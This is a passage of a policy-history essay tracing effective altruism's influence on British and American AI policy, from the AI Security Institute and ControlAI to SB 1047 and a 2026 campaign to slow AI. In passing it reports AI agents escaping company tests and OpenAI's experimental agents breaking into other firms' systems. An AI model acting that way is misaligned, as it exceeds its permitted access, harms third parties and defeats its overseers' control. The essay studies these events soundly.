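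Loss of control remained a concern for the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", but also that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. In a letter to Parliament, *Letter AI Security Institute*, he cited an international report led by Bengio and wrote that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

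The institute lost the subject that mattered most to AI ethics researchers and kept the one closest to effective altruism. That suits the movement, but Kyle's stated reasons were crime, national security and public confidence in AI. Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had asked officials in 2023 to involve more AI ethics experts, so it would be odd to blame her circle for the cut. Holmes, a Conservative peer, argues for an AI law in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026) and calls the new name unhelpful to public trust.

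The AI Security Institute's spending is better evidence of the movement's lasting influence than the institute's name. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on keeping AI under human control. It has since announced the project's first 60 grants and put total support at £27 million. Ten years earlier, hardly anyone except the movement's donors and a few rich individuals paid for alignment research. Anthropic and Amazon are among the project's backers, so at least one company is contributing to a research programme run by the body that tests its models.

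### The institute's staff and leaders

The government has backed the institute with £360 million, according to a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May 2026. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million, against $10 million for its American counterpart. In May the British institute had roughly 100 employees, from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Staff below the senior leadership earn at most £145,000 a year, and many joined after turning down pay packages worth millions. Pay that far below the industry's probably selects for people who already think the risks are serious, whether or not they have ties to effective altruism.

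Most of the leaders have no documented tie to effective altruism. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in May, came from GCHQ. By September, Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI, was a director. Hogarth, who is still the chair, sold his Anthropic shares after he joined, a decision he called "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and $1.5 trillion when it listed.

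Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, is the exception. She also advised Starmer on AI, and before her time at OpenAI she worked at GovAI, an Open Philanthropy grantee. This employment tie put someone trained in the movement's institutions in two influential posts under a Labour government. But advice to a prime minister is private, so nobody outside can tell whether hers changed a decision.

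### Access on other people's terms

The institute can test a model before release only if the company agrees, and for a time companies agreed. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public because it might find and exploit security flaws. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

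In July a committee of MPs warned that foreign powers could cut British scientists off from AI "at a whim" (Times Higher Education, *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'*, 2026). Two months later the White House asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. According to a letter from the institute quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Anthropic said that no organisation outside the United States had access to its newer Mythos 5.1. Access returned after 17 days. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) concludes that the institute can no longer take access for granted, because only a new law could oblige companies to share their models.

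The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for access at the United Nations and at a gathering of AI developers that King Charles held in Scotland. Discussing Britain's position in a Reuters story in The Indian Express, he admitted that a country that depends on foreign technology can't assume any arrangement will last.

The episode is a useful test of effective altruism's influence because the two sides wanted different things. Anthropic has closer ties to the movement than any other large AI company, and the institute's chief technology officer came from the movement's institutions, but the institute still did not get the model. For those weeks, at least, the White House's wishes mattered more than any shared background.

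Byrne, the chair of the Commons business committee, complained to de Zoete that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a meeting request and had then offered a date when Parliament was not sitting (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026).

### The promised law and the search for growth

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The wording closely matches the idea of frontier AI that GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had promoted the year before, under which the law would apply only to a few leading developers. A witness whose evidence UK Parliament published said ministers later described the planned scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness objected that a bill that narrow would do little about systems like ChatGPT. The movement's framing of the problem had outlasted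 Sunak's government, even if Labour took it from officials or companies.

The bill never came. The consultation was delayed, and a supporter of a ban on superintelligence blamed "competing priorities" in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025).

Economic growth was probably the main motive for British AI policy since 2024. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a New Statesman investigation based on dozens of mostly anonymous interviews, describes a cabinet meeting in November 2024 at which Hassabis was the guest. Ministers had spent months discovering how little money they had, and Hassabis described AI as a source of growth and of a faster, more productive state. Simon Case, then the head of the civil service, remembered "real enthusiasm" and a feeling that this was the way out of their difficulties. Hassabis had also briefed Sunak in 2023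 on whether AI threatened human existence. He therefore helped to interest two successive prime ministers in AI, first in its danger and then in the savings it might bring, which suggests that company heads had a great deal of influence over both.

Clifford, who had recruited for government at the movement's London conference, also changed emphasis. He advised Starmer and wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, a programme for building and using more AI. Ministers later gave the plan £2 billion. Kyle spoke of a "£45bn jackpot" for public services. The Tony Blair Institute, which gets most of its money from the foundation of the software billionaire Larry Ellison, had estimated savings of £37 billion a year. These hopes gave ministers a strong motive to delay a law that AI companies might dislike, but that motive is weaker evidence than a record of a company asking for the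 delay would be.

AI companies had many opportunities to lobby ministers. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* counts 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025. At the technology department, Google and DeepMind had 37 meetings, while all organisations outside the industry had 28 in total. The article argues for funding a campaign group and is by members of an organisation allied with that group, but its count is based on the government's own disclosures. Ministers meet businesses as part of their job, and the figures don't show what, if anything, ministers conceded.

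Sunak has since become a senior adviser to Anthropic. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* calls him the driving force behind the 2023 summit and notes that he made many decisions affecting the AI sector.

### ControlAI and the campaign in Parliament

The government had not introduced an AI bill, so campaigners turned to backbenchers. The most active group is ControlAI, which wants an international ban on superintelligence. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, told Politico in 2023 that effective altruists had become subservient to AI companies. In December 2024 ControlAI began writing to parliamentarians it had never met. About three staff members briefed them in person on the risk of extinction and asked each to sign a public statement.

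By 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 legislators had signed the campaign's statement. Thirty-two sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and the other 93 were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. Roughly 7 per cent of MPs had signed. Nearly half of those who did not already support the campaign before a meeting signed. The signatories cite the warnings about extinction, say that superintelligent AI would compromise national security, and ask the government to deliver the binding regulation it had promised. Because that promise was in Labour's manifesto, Labour MPs could sign without asking for more than their party had already pledged.

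The team gathered signatures impressively fast for its size, but signing takes an MP little effort. A commenter on *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, an early 2026 essay by ControlAI's strategist Gabriel Alfour, counted 35 MPs among the signatories at the time and searched for what five of them had said about AI. Only one had spoken about superintelligence. The commenter also pointed out that 33 MPs had signed a motion on the harms of chatbots, which suggests that many MPs will sign a complaint about AI. Friends of the Earth's climate campaign, one of lgonza's comparisons, won signatures from 412 MPs and an Act of Parliament within three and a half years.

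Alfour's essay is mainly an attack on the AI safety community. He argues that for a decade its think tanks, testing groups and funders avoided telling politicians plainly about extinction, because they wanted to seem respectable and avoid alienating friends in AI companies. When he tried to raise money, people repeatedly asked why he didn't pursue "less problematic projects". He also criticises the AI Security Institute for leaving extinction out of a report on AI trends. His critics replied that more money for the institute and better tests might do more good than demands for a moratorium.

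It is unclear who funds ControlAI. Its *About Us* page gives its legal form and staff but names no donors. It has appealed for money in places that effective altruists and rationalists read. In *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, posted on a forum for AI safety researchers, ControlAI estimated that $50 million a year would give it about a one in ten chance of winning a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and $500 million about three in ten. One reader called this an enormous overestimate and asked to see ControlAI's forecasting record.

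ControlAI's signatures therefore shouldn't be counted as the movement's work, but its campaign does depend on a statement the movement helped fund. Alfour says the evidence he shares most often is the 2023 extinction statement from the Center for AI Safety, whose main funder was Open Philanthropy. The first sentence of ControlAI's own statement paraphrases it. Effective altruist money has thus indirectly influenced the agenda, because a critic of the movement now uses the 2023 statement to win over MPs.

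ControlAI has also helped write legislation. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors proposed an amendment, written with ControlAI's input, that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency. The government has rejected such a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as any system that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the human authorities in charge, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill. The government said a ban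 was not the right approach.

Six days after introducing the bill, Sobel called for legislation again, this time as chair of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, he calls for a single AI regulator with power to enforce the rules. The committee's report is mostly about the traditional concerns of AI ethics, such as discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions made with AI. But it also recommends prohibiting the development of very powerful systems such as superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Sobel's role in both the bill and the report may explain why the report combines AI ethics with AI safety, though the committee also had to consider the AI agents that escaped that summer.

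The government had made no commitments by 14 November, its deadline to answer the committee, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. Neither the rights groups nor the campaigners against superintelligence had obtained the law they wanted.

### Burnham and the institute's letter

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave Narayan a seat in cabinet. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that when an MP asked about the dangers of AI in September, Burnham answered that it posed risks to national security but could also help keep people safer. In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and to look at reporting rules for serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied, in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable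 and no obligation on AI developers".

On 30 November Burnham went much further, telling a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he promises to chair a new cabinet committee on AI and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would commit governments to human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and use of the technology for good.

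Burnham relied on the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which the institute's directors wrote and he had asked them to publish. In their main conclusion, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the directors said they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They added that there was no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems.

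The prime minister's response to the institute's warning is the best evidence since 2023 that effective altruism's early work still affects policy. The movement's donors had paid for much of the research on loss of control, and its grantees had helped the institute get started. Three years later, the institute told a prime minister from another party that the danger from self-improving AI was close, and he repeated its conclusion to Parliament as his own reason to act. Good and then Bostrom had described this danger long before anyone could observe it.

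However, other explanations fit the timing just as well. Burnham had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier. A cyberattack using AI had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before, and he said November had brought more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that once ministers see AI safety as a security matter, they will accept restrictions they would otherwise reject as too costly. The attacks can explain why Burnham was alarmed, but they explain less well why he spoke about self-improvement, which Downing Street attributes to his conversations with both the institute and the company heads.

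The American response suggests that alarming events alone were not enough to prompt a warning like Burnham's. AI agents had escaped from companies' tests that summer, but President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Britain's institute may have made the difference, since it is much better funded than its American counterpart, sits inside a government department and briefed Burnham by letter. But the two leaders disagree about much else, which could also explain their different responses.

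Burnham's demands on the companies were modest compared with his warning. He asked them to be transparent and offered independent testing by the institute, which they can still refuse.

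## American AI policy, from staff lists, lobbying records and network maps

In Britain, people from the movement's organisations could work at one institute, but in the United States they are spread across congressional offices, federal agencies, think tanks and lobbying groups. This makes their influence harder to trace, and critics now draw maps of it. The first American laws on frontier AI came from the states, and a fight over one California bill is the best test of the common suspicion that the movement's proposals serve the AI companies.

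### Horizon's fellows in Congress

Members of Congress employ few technical specialists, so outside groups lend them some. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science fund such fellows, as does the newer Horizon Institute for Public Service. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) describes Horizon as effectively a creation of Open Philanthropy, which in 2022 set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. Good Ventures gave another $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

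In October 2023, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer relied on Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the House and Senate committees most involved in AI rules.

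Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, did not answer when asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. He told Politico that the programme had no policy goals of its own, did not select people for their belief in long-term AI risk and did not steer them to particular offices. But in a document from August 2022, Open Philanthropy described the fellowship as open to people who shared its concern with global catastrophes and the long-term effects of technology. It also said that it valued ideological diversity and asked for no particular worldview.

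Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. The worry was more than theoretical, because Muehlhauser, the funder's senior officer for AI policy, then held one of the four seats on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy answered that he had no financial interest in the company. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, asked only for full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Horizon's defence offers no argument against this modest request.

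It is much less clear what the fellows changed. Heinrich's office said senior aides supervised his fellow. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had mostly worked on a law about computer chips. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Senators have good reason to play down outside help, so these answers are weak evidence.

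In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their best chips to American customers before foreign ones. His office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Many effective altruists favour limits on chip sales to China, but so do national security hawks with no interest in the movement. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, had already joined Banks in letters attacking the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. Congress left the measure out of that year's final defence act.

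By then Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had also taken some. A few fellows had published essays against the apocalyptic arguments about AI. The staff lists therefore show that fellows worked for both parties. Establishing that they influenced legislation would require drafts of a bill from before and after a fellow arrived, and nobody has published any.

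### RAND and the 2023 executive order

The RAND Corporation, a large think tank, has advised the American military since the 1940s. In April and May 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it $15.5 million for work on AI and biosecurity, to spend as its head, Matheny, saw fit. That April Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist whom Politico calls a well-known effective altruist, emailed a plan for licensing advanced AI to several people in a network of policy groups. He wrote that he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties. He also asked the recipients of his email to keep the plan off the public internet and stressed that it was not a RAND report.

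RAND said that the plan was unfinished and that its rules stop funders from influencing its conclusions. In September Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risks, and Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The same year, Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley included licensing in a legislative framework, which Congress never enacted. Altman had also urged Congress to license AI companies, so the senators did not need Alstott to give them the idea.

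RAND had more success at the White House, where Matheny and Alstott had both worked under President Biden. On 30 October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful new models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. Shortly before, Matheny told an internal RAND meeting that its analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", according to the Washington Examiner. This is better evidence than any staff list, because it connects RAND's work to a specific decision and Matheny was speaking to colleagues. But he had some reason to take credit, and "informed" could describe a small contribution or a large one. From the New World, a blog hostile to AI safety laws, also sees RAND's influence in the order's use of computing power to decide which models companies must report. RAND probably did affect the decision, along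 with officials who wanted something similar. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

Grant records miss some of the groups that were then opening in Washington. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) describes three. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received Open Philanthropy money through another nonprofit. Eric Gastfriend, who had co-founded Harvard's effective altruism group, said he was funding Americans for Responsible Innovation himself. Daniel Colson started the AI Policy Institute with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance. He had once co-led a project to set up effective altruism groups at every college but was by then distancing himself from the movement. A search for people who were once active in the movement would find the two groups that grant records miss, but it would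 also find many people who have since changed their minds.

### The capture argument and SB 1047

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico in 2023 that a licensing system would entrench companies like OpenAI and Anthropic because few others could meet its terms. The critics' general argument has four premises: that the people proposing AI rules have ties to the leading companies, that the rules would cost smaller rivals more than the leaders, that the leaders therefore want the rules and lobby for them, and that lawmakers give them what they want.

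The first premise is true of much of this network, including Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Levine, disputed the second. He argued that rules for frontier models would burden only companies with vast resources, and so would help start-ups that build less dangerous systems. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, replied that any limit on who may work on "risky" AI would give today's leaders an advantage. Both arguments fit real proposals, since a licence keeps newcomers out in a way that a duty to test very large models does not. On the third premise, Altman did ask for licences, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed them because they looked "like picking winners".

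SB 1047, a bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024, tested effective altruism's influence on state policy. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and submit to outside audits. The state could have sued them if a model contributed to mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

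In California an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, and this bill's sponsors included the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety and the youth organisation Encode, now Encode AI. From the New World quotes an article from the news site Pirate Wires which claims that the center and its director, Dan Hendrycks, drafted the bill "in all but name". The article adds that Open Philanthropy had by then given the center nearly $10 million. The center's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said it had set up the lobbying arm after inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener. The article is an opponent's, but its main point does not depend on a hostile reading of the facts. A grantee of the movement's largest funder helped to produce a bill that passed both houses of the legislature.

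OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Several of California's Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed it. Hundreds of academics called it unworkable, including the researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun. Musk and more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

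Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a "false sense of security". The companies had mostly complained instead that the bill would slow innovation and that such rules were a matter for Congress. Newsom may have had other reasons that a veto message would be unlikely to mention, since the state's most valuable industry and a former Speaker of the House were urging him to reject the bill.

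The second premise is weak on this record because the $100 million threshold excluded start-ups. The third fails for every large company except Anthropic, which gave qualified support late in the process, and the fourth fails entirely. If companies captured anyone in Sacramento in 2024, the veto is more likely than the bill to have been the result.

### What passed afterwards

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's leaders. The group recommended openness about safety practices, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, contained all three. Encode co-sponsored the bill, Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to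 report a serious incident, while California allows 15 days.

Both laws make large developers publish a safety framework, a kind of document that people tied to the movement devised and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted voluntarily. The movement therefore influenced a decision, though the laws were weaker than its groups had wanted. The requirement also fits the capture argument better than SB 1047 did, because companies that already had a framework could comply cheaply. But the laws' main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they don't shut out small rivals.

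Political money linked to AI companies has since gone to opposing sides. Leading the Future, a committee that can spend without limit on elections, has spent millions against candidates who want to regulate AI. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* (2026), a newsletter article critical of the industry, also reports that an agency working for the committee's sister organisation, Build American AI, offered influencers $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat. Anthropic, on the other side, is the main funder of Public First, which supplies most of the money for a committee called Jobs and Democracy, according to The Stanford Review.

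Anthropic therefore does pay for politics that favour regulation, which gives the third premise one solid example. Its commercial interest is easiest to see in its response to cheap competition from models that anyone can download. In July 2026 it did not sign an open letter praising such models, as the blogger Simon Willison noted. Three days later it called for a crackdown on "distillation", in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of a better one, but added that it had never advocated a ban on downloadable models. A crackdown would protect Anthropic's products directly, whereas a duty to publish a safety framework mostly gives it more paperwork.

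*Trump's AI Policy Framework Leaves Most Vulnerable Exposed* (Saubestre, 2026) describes a White House framework from March 2026 that would override state AI laws if they impose "undue burdens".

### The campaign to slow AI down

In 2026 the heads of the leading companies began to ask for limits themselves. A week after OpenAI disclosed that its experimental agents had broken into other companies' systems, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026). It did not ask anyone to stop now. The technology site Notebookcheck reports that the signatories included Dario Amodei and four other co-founders of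 Anthropic, as well as Legg, Sutskever and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI then endorsed the letter as a company, saying in a statement reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that AI might one day advance so fast that the world would need to pace it.

The break-in shook even Altman, a leading advocate of fast AI development. He called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and paused some of OpenAI's training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

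On 26 August METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page report on the incident, the first by outsiders. METR, which grew out of ARC Evals, tests how dangerous and how autonomous new models are. It is best known for estimating the length of tasks an AI system can complete on its own, measured by how long they would take a skilled person.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic after about four months. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew more than 170 million views. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which urged the government and the companies to coordinate to slow down. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed it within hours.

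This is the best evidence so far for the capture argument's third premise. A slowdown that applied to everyone would also hold back the leaders' rivals, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. But endorsing an essay commits a company to nothing, and OpenAI's president was helping to pay for a campaign against candidates who favoured regulation. A company that wanted binding limits would support a particular bill and accept the consequences. The heads of two other very large companies, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, argued against a broad slowdown. Nvidia sells chips to all of these developers.

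### Checking the maps link by link

The Stanford Review describes the whole sequence as a premeditated effort by effective altruists, and traces nearly everyone involved back to the movement. The pseudonymous conservative blogger DataRepublican also tried to map the network that September, after X users looked into METR's funding and repeatedly found the label "effective altruism". Individual links on such maps are easy to check, and two of the links in the Review's account are wrong.

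The first concerns Encode, which helped organise the letter. The Review ties it to the movement through two donors, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, and claims that Tallinn founded and leads both. Tallinn is the fund's main funder, but he was one of five co-founders of the institute, which the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre have run. The institute's largest donation came from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin. The institute is close to the movement and endorsed its definition of effective altruism, so Encode is still linked to the movement, but less strongly than the Review claims.

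The second concerns Steven Adler, who with Page Hedley leads Guidelight AI Standards, the letter's other organiser. The Review notes that Adler once worked at the Roots of Progress Institute and calls its founder, Jason Crawford, a "fellow effective altruist". Crawford is a leading advocate of progress studies, which looks for ways to speed up technological and economic progress. In 2021 he asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to help him find the crux of the disagreement between progress studies and effective altruism. Adler's years of safety work at OpenAI explain his interest in AI safety far better than his time at the institute does.

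Other links hold up to different degrees.

| Link | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund | A real employment tie. FTX's fund had closed more than a year before Hedley's time there |
| Adler gave to the Jobs and Democracy committee, as did a group that Anthropic funds | Shared politics, and a link to a company. He gave in April, before the incident |
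| Beth Barnes, who runs METR, has had an account on the movement's forum since 2014 | Little, since anyone can open one. But Barnes also founded a student effective altruism society, which suggests real membership |
| Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of the METR and Redwood report, worked at Coefficient Giving | A strong employment tie. Cotra also co-founded a student group at Berkeley |
| Buck Shlegeris of Redwood once dated Caroline Ellison, who went to prison over FTX | Nothing about AI policy |

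On this evidence, METR and Redwood have the strongest ties to effective altruism, and readers of their report are entitled to know that. These ties don't make the report's findings wrong, and OpenAI had disclosed the incident before the report came out.

The Review also notes that two congressmen who introduced AI bills on 23 July, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Jay Obernolte, had Anthropic among their top two sources of campaign money. Companies can't give directly to candidates for Congress, so such money comes from employees and company-linked committees. This is an ordinary lobbying tie to a company, like those journalists report in oil or banking, whatever its founders think of effective altruism.

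A deeper problem is that the maps lack a baseline. In a small field with one dominant funder, almost any two people will have a grant, an employer or a flatmate in common, even if they never planned anything together. The method also sweeps in effective altruism's critics. Coxon's alleged publicists have worked for Yudkowsky and for Timnit Gebru, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* (2026). Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, is one of the movement's fiercest critics, yet a map of shared publicists would place her two steps from Coxon.

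DataRepublican uses philosophy to explain the motives behind the links, arguing that effective altruists need only show that the chance of extinction isn't zero to justify almost any means of reducing it. Some arguments for longtermism do give great weight to tiny probabilities, but most people who warn about AI don't think the probability is tiny. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic and publicly backed Coxon, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Even if that number seems absurd, it doesn't take a special moral theory to explain why someone who believes it would want to slow down.

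### Planned publicity or a common plan

Coxon planned the announcement. The Stanford Review reports that his X account was less than a week old and had no followers, and that the Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted. Three accounts shared the post within 15 minutes, including those of Calvin, who had moved from the Center for AI Safety to Encode, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote a well-known forecast of AI disaster.

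Accounts differ on how much professional help Coxon had. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), a partisan summary of reporting by Pirate Wires, describes an email of 9 September in which a communications firm called DEY. tried to book an interview for him. Two people with direct knowledge told Pirate Wires that the firm was working with Coxon. It had also booked interviews for Nate Soares, who heads MIRI, to coincide with Coxon's. That same day, a Fox News presenter asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward, and he replied, "Not at all."

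If the email is genuine, that answer was at best misleading. Coxon's denial to the Washington Post was narrower. He said he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it, and an email from the following day doesn't contradict that. He acknowledged gathering about ten people in a group chat to spread the post. The Post wrote that his accusers had "little evidence", which Althouse (2026), in *I’m real and these are my real beliefs*, took to mean they had some. Coxon says in Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* that he decided on his own to leave, then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, who quickly amplified him.

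Few of Jacob Coxon's critics think he was lying about his fears. Goertzel (2026), an AI researcher who dislikes talk of extinction, calls those fears heartfelt in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. But he argues that Coxon belonged to an organised group of believers before he joined OpenAI or Anthropic, and that the group helped him choose when to speak out. Coxon did spend part of his twenties among London's rationalists, so his fears probably predate both jobs. He also gave up money by leaving Anthropic two months before he would have received his shares, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, though he still owned some shares in OpenAI.

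Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares the post, which drew 170 million views, with earlier ones that made much the same point. Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and a safety researcher's departure from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. The movement's network existed on both occasions, so publicity alone doesn't explain the difference. By September, though, senior colleagues were willing to support Coxon in public, and Americans had turned against data centres. In one survey, 64 per cent said that building them rapidly was not a good thing. Lichtenberg also suggests a cascade, in which people believe and repeat a claim because they keep seeing it. This can happen whether the claim is true or false, and a small early push, such as ten friends in a group chat, may be enough to start it.

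A common plan would require the letter's organisers, METR, Coxon and Amodei to have agreed on their parts, and a premeditated one would require them to have started before OpenAI's agents escaped. The closest thing to evidence is that Calvin, who worked for an organiser of the letter, was among the first to share Coxon's post, which connects one person to two of the steps. The rest of the Review's case is the order of events, but each event was public, and anyone alarmed by one could respond with the next. Nobody has produced a message showing that Amodei knew of Coxon's plans, and having a departing employee accuse the company of gambling with people's lives would be an odd way to promote a share sale a few weeks later.

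The campaign changed what politicians discussed, though it did not persuade President Trump. Twenty-seven members of Congress reposted Coxon. The Republican Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders cited Coxon in a letter inviting senators to a private briefing.

### The administration's attacks and the replies

Trump's advisers had begun to blame effective altruists for public distrust of AI a year earlier. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, described a "Doomer Industrial Complex" behind a $1 billion campaign. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces the figure to the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups and attributes much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. The known grants make $1 billion plausible, but that sum includes money for laboratories and research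 salaries as well as advocacy. As evidence of the campaign's effect, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many other ways for the poll to show how "propaganda money" affected opinion.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made a better point in reply, telling Roytburg that most people worry about AI causing cheating, bias and lost jobs, not about the dangers the billionaires discuss. A propaganda campaign by the billionaires would probably have spread their own fears instead.

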